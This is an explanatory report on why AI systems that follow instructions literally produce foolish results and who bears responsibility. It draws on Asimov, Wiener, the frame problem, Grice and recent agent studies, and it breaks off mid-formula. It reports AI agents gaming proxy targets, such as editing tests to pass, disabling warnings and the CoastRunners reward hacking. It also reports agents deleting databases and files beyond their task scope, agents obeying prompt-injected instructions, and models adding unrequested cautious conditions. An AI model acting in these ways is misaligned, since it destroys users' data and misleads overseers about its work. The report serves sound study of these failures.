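# Literal instruction-following in AI systems: why it produces foolish results and who is responsible

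## What counts as doing as told and looking stupid

A machine follows instructions literally when it acts on the words, settings or code a person gives it without filling in anything the person left unsaid. The result can satisfy the instruction and still look foolish, since people seldom put everything they want into an order. Writers on automation have worried about this since at least the 1940s. It matters more now that companies let AI models run commands, edit files and send email with little supervision, because a misread order can delete a folder instead of just producing an odd sentence. Such failures raise the questions of where, between the person's wish and the machine's act, things went wrong and who is responsible. A science-fiction story provides an early example that raises both questions.

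### An order on Mercury

In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, go to a disused mining station on Mercury. The photo-cell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan tells their one modern robot, Speedy, that they need some selenium, names a pool seventeen miles away and adds "Go get it." Five hours later the robot has not come back. Donovan tracks it by radio and finds it running in a rough circle around the pool.

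Powell traces this behavior to the three rules in the robot's brain: it may not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Each rule exerts a push of varying strength. The robot was so expensive that its makers had strengthened the self-preservation rule in this model. Donovan had given his order casually ("It was pure routine"), so the push to obey was weak. Volcanic carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, was seeping out at the pool, so the danger grew as the robot came nearer.

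Powell's explanation can be written algebraically. Let O be the strength of the order and D(r) the strength of self-preservation at distance r from the pool, which rises as r shrinks. The robot advances where O is greater than D(r) and retreats where O is smaller, so it circles the pool at the distance where the two are equal. A weaker order or a stronger self-preservation rule widens the circle, while an order strong enough to exceed D at the pool's edge removes it. The engineers' first remedy fails for the same reason. They throw down oxalic acid, which releases more carbon monoxide, and the robot retreats until the gas drifts off, then returns to where it was. Powell finally walks out into lethal sunlight in front of the robot, and the first rule overrides the other two.

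Several people contributed to this. Donovan gave the order without emphasis, although the advance notices for the model had mentioned the stronger self-preservation rule. He also didn't say that two lives depended on the errand, which under the story's rules would presumably have made the first rule apply from the start. In his defence, he knew nothing of the gas, and "Go get it" is how most people would speak to a capable assistant. The makers built a machine whose obedience depended on tone of voice. Whoever planned the expedition sent the men out with a single up-to-date robot that had not yet been field-tested. After the rescue, Donovan sent Speedy for selenium again, this time "at all cost", and had it in 42 minutes. He had also picked a different pool, however, so the success doesn't prove that the wording was to blame.

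Powell tells the robot that it was not at fault, and neither man settles who was. "Fault" could mean three things here. A person or thing is causally responsible for a result if it would not have happened that way without them, so both Donovan and the gas were causally responsible. A person is morally responsible for a result if others can fairly praise or blame them for it, which on most accounts requires some control over what happened and some chance of foreseeing it. A person or company is legally responsible for a result if the law penalizes them or requires them to pay compensation for it, whether or not they deserve blame. Some philosophers argue that a harm done by a machine can have many causes even though no person meets the usual conditions for blame, which is called a responsibility gap.

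### The people and the parts

Speedy's errand illustrates most of the terms needed here. An *instruction* is what a person tells a system to do, in words, settings or code. Speedy's instruction was Donovan's few short sentences. The *specification* is everything anyone has written down about what the system should achieve and avoid, including, in this case, the instruction, the three rules and the strength the makers gave each rule. *Intent* is what the person giving the instruction wanted, stated or not. Donovan wanted selenium at the station before the photo-cells failed.

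The *operator* is the person who gives the system its instructions and sets it to work (Donovan). The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system into service and decides what it may access, and the *developer* is the organisation that trains or builds it and chooses its default behaviour. One person can fill more than one role. For example, someone who runs an AI system on a home computer both instructs it and decides which files it can access.

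Other documents use these words differently, which confuses arguments about blame. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, uses "operator" for everyone from the company that makes a system to the importer and the organisation that uses it. The Act's "provider" is close to what this report calls the developer, and its "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operators" for those who build products on the company's programming interface and "users" for the people who interact with the models.

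An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending email. The *harness* is the software around the model that carries out those actions and enforces permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The operator types a task, and the harness passes it to the model. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness may ask the operator for approval. It then executes the call and returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds. Because the model never touches files directly, whether a bad request does damage depends on the harness and on what the deployer has allowed.

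### Wiener's warning

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published eighteen years after Asimov's story, contains the best-known statement of the gap between specification and intent. Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had watched checkers programs learn to beat their programmers, told users of such machines to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. He cites W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He also describes a factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsellable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

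Wiener's warning was about machines that we cannot effectively interrupt once they have started, because they act too fast and too irrevocably for us to learn in time that something is wrong. People who quote the warning often leave out this condition. A badly stated purpose is only a nuisance in a machine that its owner can watch and stop. Speedy's case meets the condition because of distance rather than speed, since radio on the sunlit side of Mercury carried no more than two miles and Donovan could not correct his order. The condition also means that trouble can be avoided either by stating the purpose better or by making it easier to intervene, and different people may be able to do each.

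Wiener described a further difficulty in terms of slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Similarly, a machine with enough judgement to correct a poor order also has enough to depart from a good one.

### Five failures under one name

People tend to describe quite different mishaps as a machine "just doing what it was told". Suppose a museum archivist has an agent tidying a folder of scanned photographs.

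Suppose an archivist who wants to remove unfinished scans types "delete every file with 'draft' in its name", and an AI agent deletes a picture called "Draft horses, 1911". This is literal obedience, because the deletion fits the instruction as worded but not what the archivist meant. The archivist is partly at fault, since a clearer instruction would have saved the picture. But the developer decided how far the model should look past the wording, and a human assistant would probably have paused before deleting a picture of horses.

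Suppose the archivist types "make some room in this folder", and the agent deletes the large original scans on the assumption that the small copies will do. The instruction was underspecified, meaning that it fitted more than one course of action even with the context available. The agent guessed wrongly at the archivist's intent. It was not being too literal, because it assumed a great deal that the archivist never said. The PocketOS database deletion belongs in the same category. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that, by the agent's own account, nobody had asked it to delete anything. In such cases, deciding who is at fault means asking why the agent could act on a guess without checking, and why it had the power to delete originals at all.

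In another session the archivist begins with "never touch the 1911 folder", and two hours later the agent deletes files from it. The instruction was clear, but the agent either ignored it or had lost it. Harnesses shorten the history of a long session to save space, which can remove an early instruction. Telling operators to write better prompts fixes neither problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone does not solve the problem of dropped instructions, because the model no longer has the text to follow. Whoever builds the harness has to fix that.

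The museum might instead judge the agent by the number of duplicate warnings in its catalogue software, and the agent might switch the warnings off, which brings the count to zero but leaves the duplicates in place. The agent would then be gaming a proxy target, a measurable goal that someone has given a system in place of what people want. The archivist's instructions may have been unobjectionable, so the question of responsibility shifts to the people who chose the measure and those who trained the model to maximize scores.

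Finally, the agent may understand the task but write the command incorrectly. For example, it correctly decides to delete a folder named "old scans" but leaves out the quotation marks, so the computer reads the name as two names and deletes a different folder called "scans". Zhong and colleagues report a real case in which an agent tried to remove a file named "~", a character that also stands for the user's home directory on many systems, and wiped the home directory. A backup would have helped, but it isn't clear that rewording the instruction would have.

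The same study gives a rough idea of how often different kinds of failure occur. It sorts 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, by cause, and a report can have more than one cause. The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the scope of its task in 50, ignored an instruction in 38, had lost an instruction in 28, and used a tool incorrectly in 27. These categories only partly match the five failures above. "Wrong goal" includes agents that altered a program's tests to make them pass, which is gaming, and agents that deleted files when asked to archive them, which contradicts the instruction. In a further 21 reports, the agent obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read, which is known as prompt injection.

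The researchers did not count cases of literal obedience, because they excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Their figures therefore cannot show that literal obedience is rare, but they do show that many incidents a newspaper reader might blame on it have some other cause.

Sorting a case does not identify a single culprit. Zhong and colleagues found the model to be a cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness in 218, so at least 96 reports must involve both. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, treats agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and the authority that people have delegated. Sorting does rule out bad accusations. For example, an archivist whose clear prohibition fell out of the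 session's history was not careless with words.

### Stupid to whom?

When Donovan first meets Speedy near the pool, the robot staggers and recites Gilbert and Sullivan, and Donovan concludes that it is drunk. Once Powell remembers the strengthened rule, he sees the same behaviour as the result of two rules in balance. Calling an act "stupid" (or "drunk") describes how it looks to someone who knows, or thinks they know, what it was for.

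In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) argues that the chatbot and search answers that circulated as jokes in 2024, such as the advice to eat at least one small rock a day, were in a sense correct. Almost everyone who typed the question wanted something funny to share, not dietary advice, and a sensible reply would have disappointed them. The joke also depends on an imagined naive user who might take the answer seriously, though nobody in the conversation has met one. Sarkar therefore asks researchers to stop presenting these answers as examples of AI failure, partly because they crowd out serious examples.

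The claim about what askers wanted rests more on plausibility than on measurement, though Sarkar's appendix quotes Google's statement that practically no one had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. The argument also applies only to answers, not to actions such as an agent deleting the museum's originals, where the loss is the same whether or not anyone finds it funny. Sarkar acknowledges that subtler errors can mislead people who ask in earnest.

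The essay's discussion of the usual excuses is more useful for questions of responsibility. One excuse is that the model processes text in chunks and has no access to single letters, so it makes no sense to ask it to count them. Another is that the answer is right in some other context, as when 9.11 is "higher" than 9.9 if the numbers are software versions. A third is that the source material is to blame. Sarkar observes that all three clear the system by implying that the user did something wrong. "It only did what you said" does the same. It accurately describes the case of the draft horses, but it leaves open whether the archivist should have foreseen the problem or the developer should have built a system that checks before it deletes.

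## What an instruction leaves out and how a listener fills it in

The archivist who lost "Draft horses, 1911" could have typed a better instruction, such as "delete every file with 'draft' in its name unless the word belongs to the picture's title". That would have kept the file, but it would still have deleted a finished scan that a colleague forgot to rename and a draft that somebody was still working on. The archivist could add a clause for each of these and would then think of others. People rarely write instructions this way, because whoever receives them normally supplies the missing conditions.

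*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity. Ambiguity is a property of the words, as with "bank", while underspecification also depends on context, so the same sentence can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, although "handle" could equally have meant rejecting it or asking the user. The instruction would have been complete in an office where "handle" had always meant "pay".

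### Why nobody can write everything down

Early AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to write down everything a program needs to know to act. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy would reach its goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that this plan works, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

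Logic does not supply the assumption that an action leaves everything else unchanged, because a description of what the action changes implies nothing about the rest. With n actions and m facts that might change, a programmer may need as many as n × m extra statements saying that a given action does not affect a given fact. A hundred actions and a thousand facts could require 100,000 of these statements, nearly all too obvious for anyone to think of. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem.

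Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless an action changes them, and Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution covers a wide class of cases. A related difficulty is that endlessly many things could stop an action from working. McCarthy later called this the qualification problem, and it matters more for instructions. He illustrated it with the old puzzle about missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in a small boat. Someone might propose walking upstream to a bridge and argue that the puzzle never rules one out. That person has understood every word but missed the point of the puzzle, which relies on listeners to assume unstated details, such as that the boat has oars.

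In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the frame problem with a story about three robots. One of them, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon and plans to pull the wagon out of the room. R1 gets the battery out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

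The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. Faced with the same wagon, it proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. The next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb goes off too.

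R2D1's failure is the most instructive, because the robot must consider each implication before dismissing it. People somehow avoid most of this work. Dennett observes that someone making a midnight snack relies on the fact that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, without ever thinking about it. An operator writing an instruction relies on thousands of such facts and cannot list them, having never needed to think about them. This is a partial defence for operators accused of carelessness, but a weaker one if they had encountered the missing condition before.

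Dennett was writing about systems that deduce consequences from a list of facts. A language model does not work that way, and if asked, it will readily answer that mayonnaise does not damage knives. But it can still make R1's mistake of having a fact and failing to use it.

Economists and lawyers recognize a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Nobody writes one, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting a clause for a remote possibility costs more than it is worth, and some of what matters to them is impossible to prove in court. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare incomplete contracts with the goals that designers give to AI systems. In one of their examples, designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room with a vase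 in the way. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because law, custom and the likely reaction of colleagues fill the gap. Lawyers call such unwritten provisions implied terms, and the robot has none unless somebody builds them in.

If incomplete instructions are as normal as incomplete contracts, then an operator who forgot to mention the vase did what every employer does, and it makes sense to ask who was supposed to supply the implied terms. The developer trains general norms into a model, and the deployer is better placed to add the customs of a particular workplace. The comparison is weaker on timing, because a gap in a contract usually surfaces as a dispute that the parties can take to court, whereas an agent fills the gap within seconds and may have deleted the files before the operator learns of it.

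### How hearers work out what speakers mean

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. He presented it in lectures in 1967 and published it as *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate towards its purpose. They expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what the speaker believes and has evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear and brief.

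In Grice's best-known example, someone standing beside a stranded car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it is. The reply is presumably meant to help, and the passer-by must know that a garage helps only if it is open and has petrol to sell. Grice called this sort of meaning an implicature. It differs from the meaning of the words themselves because the speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction, for example by adding "but it may be shut".

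Grice's account covers actions as well as remarks. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. The account therefore applies naturally to instructions, where the hearer contributes by doing something. But Grice did not say how strongly a hearer should believe an implicature, or what to do when two expectations conflict.

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned the idea into a calculation in 2012, now known as the Rational Speech Acts model. Let u be the words a speaker uses and m a meaning the speaker might have. P(m) is the probability the listener gives to that meaning before hearing anything, and T(u, m) is 1 if the words fit the meaning and 0 if they do not. The model starts from an imaginary literal listener:

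L₀(m | u) ∝ T(u, m) × P(m)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", with the results scaled so that they add up to 1. This listener discards the meanings that the words rule out and leaves the odds among the others unchanged. A speaker then chooses words with that listener in mind:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of an expression, for example the effort of typing it. The number α, known as rationality, sets how reliably the speaker picks the best expression. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

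L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

A manager who types "delete the old reports" may mean all the old reports, or only those that newer versions have replaced. That wording fits both meanings, while "delete every old report" fits only the first. Let the two meanings be equally likely beforehand, the two expressions take equal effort, and α equal 1.

The literal listener gives each meaning a probability of 0.5 on hearing "delete the old reports", and gives the wider meaning a probability of 1 on hearing "delete every old report". With α at 1 and no difference in cost, the speaker uses each expression in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would reach the right meaning. For the wider meaning, those probabilities are 0.5 and 1, so the speaker says "delete the old reports" one third of the time and "delete every old report" two thirds of the time. For the narrower meaning, they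 are 0.5 and 0, so the speaker always says "delete the old reports".

| What the manager means | Chance of "delete the old reports" | Chance of "delete every old report" |
|---|---|---|
| All old reports | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only superseded reports | 1 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener compares the two figures in the middle column. The narrower meaning has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%. The manager didn't mention superseded reports, but someone who wanted everything deleted would probably have said "every".

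That conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the manager has just complained about a full disk, so the listener starts out 90% confident that the manager wants everything deleted, the probability of the narrower meaning ends up at only 19%. If the manager is typing in a hurry and the longer expression carries a penalty of ln 2 (about 0.69), the probability of the narrower meaning falls from 75% to 67%, because leaving out a word is weaker evidence for that meaning when typing it takes effort.

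A third change poses a bigger problem for the theory. Suppose the manager could just as easily have typed "delete the superseded reports". A manager with the narrower meaning in mind would then use the vague expression only a third of the time, exactly like a manager with the wider one, and the listener's estimate returns to 50%. So the answer depends on which alternatives the listener thinks the speaker considered, and the formulas do not supply that list. In Frank and Goodman's experiments, the list was short and visible. People saw three simple shapes and bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word, and the model predicted their bets closely. An agent working through a company's file store has no such list.

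### How often language models guess right

Language models have learned a lot about what people usually want. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this the models apply without being told. They studied prompts that a deployer writes once and a model then follows for every customer. The tasks were explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. For each task, they compiled 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a model's brainstorming and an analysis of errors, all of which at least one of three human annotators thought important. They then wrote prompts that stated ten of these requirements and checked whether the outputs met the other ten anyway.

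In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Deployers are also most likely to forget these situational requirements, because a few test runs may never trigger them.

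Some of this is closer to habit than to guessing. A model that avoids special characters by habit meets a requirement to avoid them without inferring anything about the person who wrote the prompt, whereas Grice's hearer reasons from what this speaker said on this occasion. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the common formatting preferences into the models. The guesses are also unstable, which looks more like habit than inference. Success on a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt left it unstated. When the developer updated the model, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly double the share for stated ones. Outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version.

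A deployer could test a travel assistant, find that it warns about storms, and lose the warnings a month later without changing a word of its instructions. The deployer relied on behaviour that nobody had promised, and the developer changed it, perhaps without knowing that anyone depended on it. Developers can also deliberately change how literally a model interprets its instructions.

Stating every requirement did not solve the problem. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but others were met far less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues then used a program to search for the best subset of requirements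 to state. The prompts it found were 41 to 45% shorter and worked 3.8% better on average. Leaving requirements out can therefore be sensible, provided someone has checked what the model does by default.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers generated the prompts rather than collecting them from working products. Newer models may guess more of the unstated requirements, but in this study the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of them, only about a fifth more than Llama 3.3.

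### Looking before acting

An agent has an advantage over a chatbot answering a single question, because it can look things up before it acts. In an example from *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other things from earlier browsing. Unless the agent checks the cart and removes them first, it will buy those too. The instruction listed the right items but left out what was already in the cart, which the user had probably forgotten. The agent could not have worked this out from the wording alone.

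To see how often agents go wrong like this, the researchers looked at 60 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-5-mini, half from a text simulation of household chores and half from a set of simulated phone and web apps. In 19 of the 60, the agent acted without a fact it could have looked up. For example, an agent told to delete a payment card everywhere deleted it from one app and assumed that no other app stored one. In 30 runs, the agent had already seen the fact it needed and acted against it, as R1 did. These proportions are rough because the sample is small and a model or a simple script sorted the runs. Still, gathering more information would not have prevented the larger group of errors.

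ACCORD, the researchers' remedy, interrupts the agent before every action that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. A second model rereads the session for facts that bear on the action and looks up missing ones with read-only queries. It then either approves the action or blocks it and gives the agent the conflicting evidence, without adding an opinion. On the harder app tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. Having GPT-5-mini criticize and refine its own proposed actions lowered its rate slightly, to 40.1%.

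The timing of the search mattered. On the easier app tasks, where GPT-5-mini started at 63.7%, telling the agent to survey its surroundings first lowered the rate to 61.9%. Telling it to inspect actual contents instead of assuming them raised the rate to 69.6%, both instructions together gave 72.0%, and the full method reached 78.0%. Jiang and colleagues explain that an early survey happens before the agent has settled on an action, so there is no way yet to tell which facts will matter. A drop of 1.8 points with one model is weak evidence by itself, but the explanation fits Dennett's story. R1D1 and R2D1 got stuck working through implications because nothing narrowed their search, and asking only what could make this particular order wrong narrows it considerably.

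These checks require extra model calls, and whoever builds the harness has to add them. They also work only when the environment contains the answer. In the benchmark tasks, an agent can determine the correct outcome from the simulated apps. But with the payment request that She and colleagues describe, an agent could read the user's whole inbox and still not know whether "handle" meant pay or refuse.

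### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a man posted a question on the social network Mastodon: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The question is a simple test of gap-filling because it leaves unstated that the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that he had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and that all four recommended walking.

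Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, asked 53 of them the question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose "drive" on the first try. In ten repeats, five chose it every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose "drive". Some models gave the correct answer for reasons that had nothing to do with the car. The answer from Perplexity's Sonar was that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

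Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later, undated poll, asked 35 models, of which 22 said walk and 12 correctly said drive. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose to drive, while Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose to walk. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly, so newer models were not always better. A single answer was not reliable either, since Grok 4 said walk after being right ten times out of ten in the earlier test. Developers have since replaced the newest of these models, so the results show how models answered around the middle of 2026, not how today's leading models would answer.

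A correct reply to the original wording has also lost much of its value as evidence. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says models have now learned the example from the internet. The poll suggests that not all had, but Perplexity's Sonar Pro identified the question as "the car wash test" in its answer.

The question is also odd, because somebody who wants a clean car and knows what a car wash is would not normally ask whether to walk there. A hearer who assumes, as Grice says hearers do, that the question has a sensible purpose may imagine a situation in which walking is a real option, perhaps because the car is already there or the speaker only wants to buy sponges. Imagining such a situation could explain why some people said to walk, though haste could too. It is a poor excuse for most of the models, because the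 reasons in their answers were fuel, time and exercise.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a better test, made up of 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden condition, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A model that understands the condition should change its answer. Its score is p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is how often it chooses the cautious option (such as driving) when the condition applies, and p₂ is how often it does so when the condition is absent. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on an ordinary test.

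Human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their ratings had helped to select the questions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better, at 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82. It never missed a condition that applied, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of cases where nothing required it. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed present ones. They therefore add requirements that nobody had, which the popular picture of the literal-minded machine leaves out. Conditions like the car wash's, where an object has to be in a certain place, were an exception. In a broader set of questions, 14 models averaged 61.5% on these, against 82 to 93% on other kinds of hidden condition.

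The same researchers tested how distance affects the answer in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a coffee shop. The distance to the car wash is irrelevant to anyone who understands that the car must come along. But in all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve for both errands, and the need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving. Six models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh recommended driving at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

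Models often fail to apply facts they can state. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise among numbers, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had already failed. When GLM-5.1 identified the problem, it carried on with the task anyway 86.2% of the time. Models that had failed could often supply the underlying fact when the researchers asked about it without the task.

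Studies differ on whether an operator can fix this with a better prompt. Wu and colleagues report that a short additional prompt closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and found that only one of the twelve combinations improved the paired score. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions where the condition applied, but did not make it better at detecting whether a condition was present. The two findings are compatible because every one of Wu and colleagues' questions contains an impossibility. A prompt that makes a model more likely to treat any question as flawed will therefore raise its score, even if it would also make the model's answers to ordinary questions worse.

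A prompt that works by itself may also fail in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. When the same text was placed inside two versions of a longer prompt from a working product, the model gave no correct answers in 20 attempts with one version and six in 20 with the other. The test covered only one question and one model, but the pattern agrees with what Yang and colleagues found about long lists of requirements. It also limits what anyone can fairly expect of operators, who may phrase a request well and still get a foolish answer because of a deployer's prompt they cannot see.

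## When the instruction is a target to maximise

Many AI systems receive their goal as a number to maximise instead of a sentence. Someone writes a scoring function, which scores whatever the system does, and the system looks for the behaviour that scores highest. In reinforcement learning, where the score is called the reward, the system tries many actions during training, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

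An order such as "catalogue these photographs" describes a job, and a human helper stops when it is done. A scoring function has no natural stopping point, because a higher score always counts as better. It also covers every action open to the system, including those its author never considered. A helper whose order does not mention fragile glass negatives has to think about what the speaker would want, but a scoring function that omits them in effect gives them a value of zero, so the system will break any number of them to gain a point.

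Let A be the set of actions the system could take, S(a) the proxy score of action a, and V(a) the value of that action by the true goal. The system picks

a* = argmax S(a), for a in A

where "argmax" means the action with the largest score. V appears nowhere in the formula, so wherever S and V disagree, S decides.

Suppose a museum wants catalogue entries that help people find pictures, but scores its cataloguing agent by the number of entries it completes overnight. A wrong entry does more harm than a right one does good, because someone has to find and correct it, so let V be the number of right entries minus twice the number of wrong ones.

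| What the agent does | Entries (S) | Right | Wrong | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes each photograph separately | 200 | 190 | 10 | 170 |
| Describes one photograph per box and copies the text to the rest | 900 | 700 | 200 | 300 |
| Pastes one description onto everything | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 | −9,700 |

The agent chooses the fourth option and pastes one description onto everything, which is much worse than doing nothing. But the first three options rank in the same order by score and by usefulness. A museum that tested a weaker agent, one that never found the fourth option, would see score and usefulness rise together and conclude that the score was sound. The same score can become harmful with a more capable agent that finds the fourth option.

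*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows how hard it is to write a score without this weakness. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. If a system can mix its actions in any proportions, the only useful unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the true goal does. Even the first three rows of the table fail this test. An agent that copies text on three nights in ten and does nothing on the other seven averages 270 entries, compared with 200 from honest work, but its true value averages 90 instead of 170. The theorem establishes that such changes in behaviour exist, but not that a given system will find them or that they will do much harm. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the system has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from.

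Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose. In reinforcement learning the usual name is reward hacking.

### The CoastRunners boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example. OpenAI was training agents to play computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and they get no points for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

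The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The boat did not disobey its instructions, because they did not include the fact that the game was a race. The game's designers wrote the score for people who already knew that, and it presumably worked well enough for them. The problem arose because OpenAI gave the score to a learning system that had no other information about the game. As both developer and operator, OpenAI was solely responsible for the mistake. It was harmless because the circling was easy to spot and the researchers could stop the game.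 Wiener's warning assumed that an owner could not stop the machine.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is given for steps towards a goal and makes learning easier than rewarding only the final result. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the developer assigns a value to every position, such as how far along the course it is, and the agent's reward for each move is the value of its new position minus that of its old one. If later rewards aren't discounted, an agent that circles back to where it started gets no shaping reward overall. In the lagoon, the agent could keep adding to its score because the same targets gave points on every lap.

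Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies: having the agent imitate human players, having people judge its runs, or training it on many similar games so that it picks up the common-sense idea that the goal of a race is to finish. They saw a danger in the last, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where much more was at stake.

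### Reading the score as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat its score as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She has only dirt paths and lawns in mind, so her score covers only those. If the robot later meets lava and takes the score literally, it may drive straight in.

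The method assumes that designers tend to choose scores that produce good behaviour in the situations they are thinking about. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice gave to each kind of terrain and w the weights that she truly cares about. Let φ̃ be the amount of each terrain that the robot covers, on average, when it follows w̃ on Alice's test map. The robot's belief about the true weights is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

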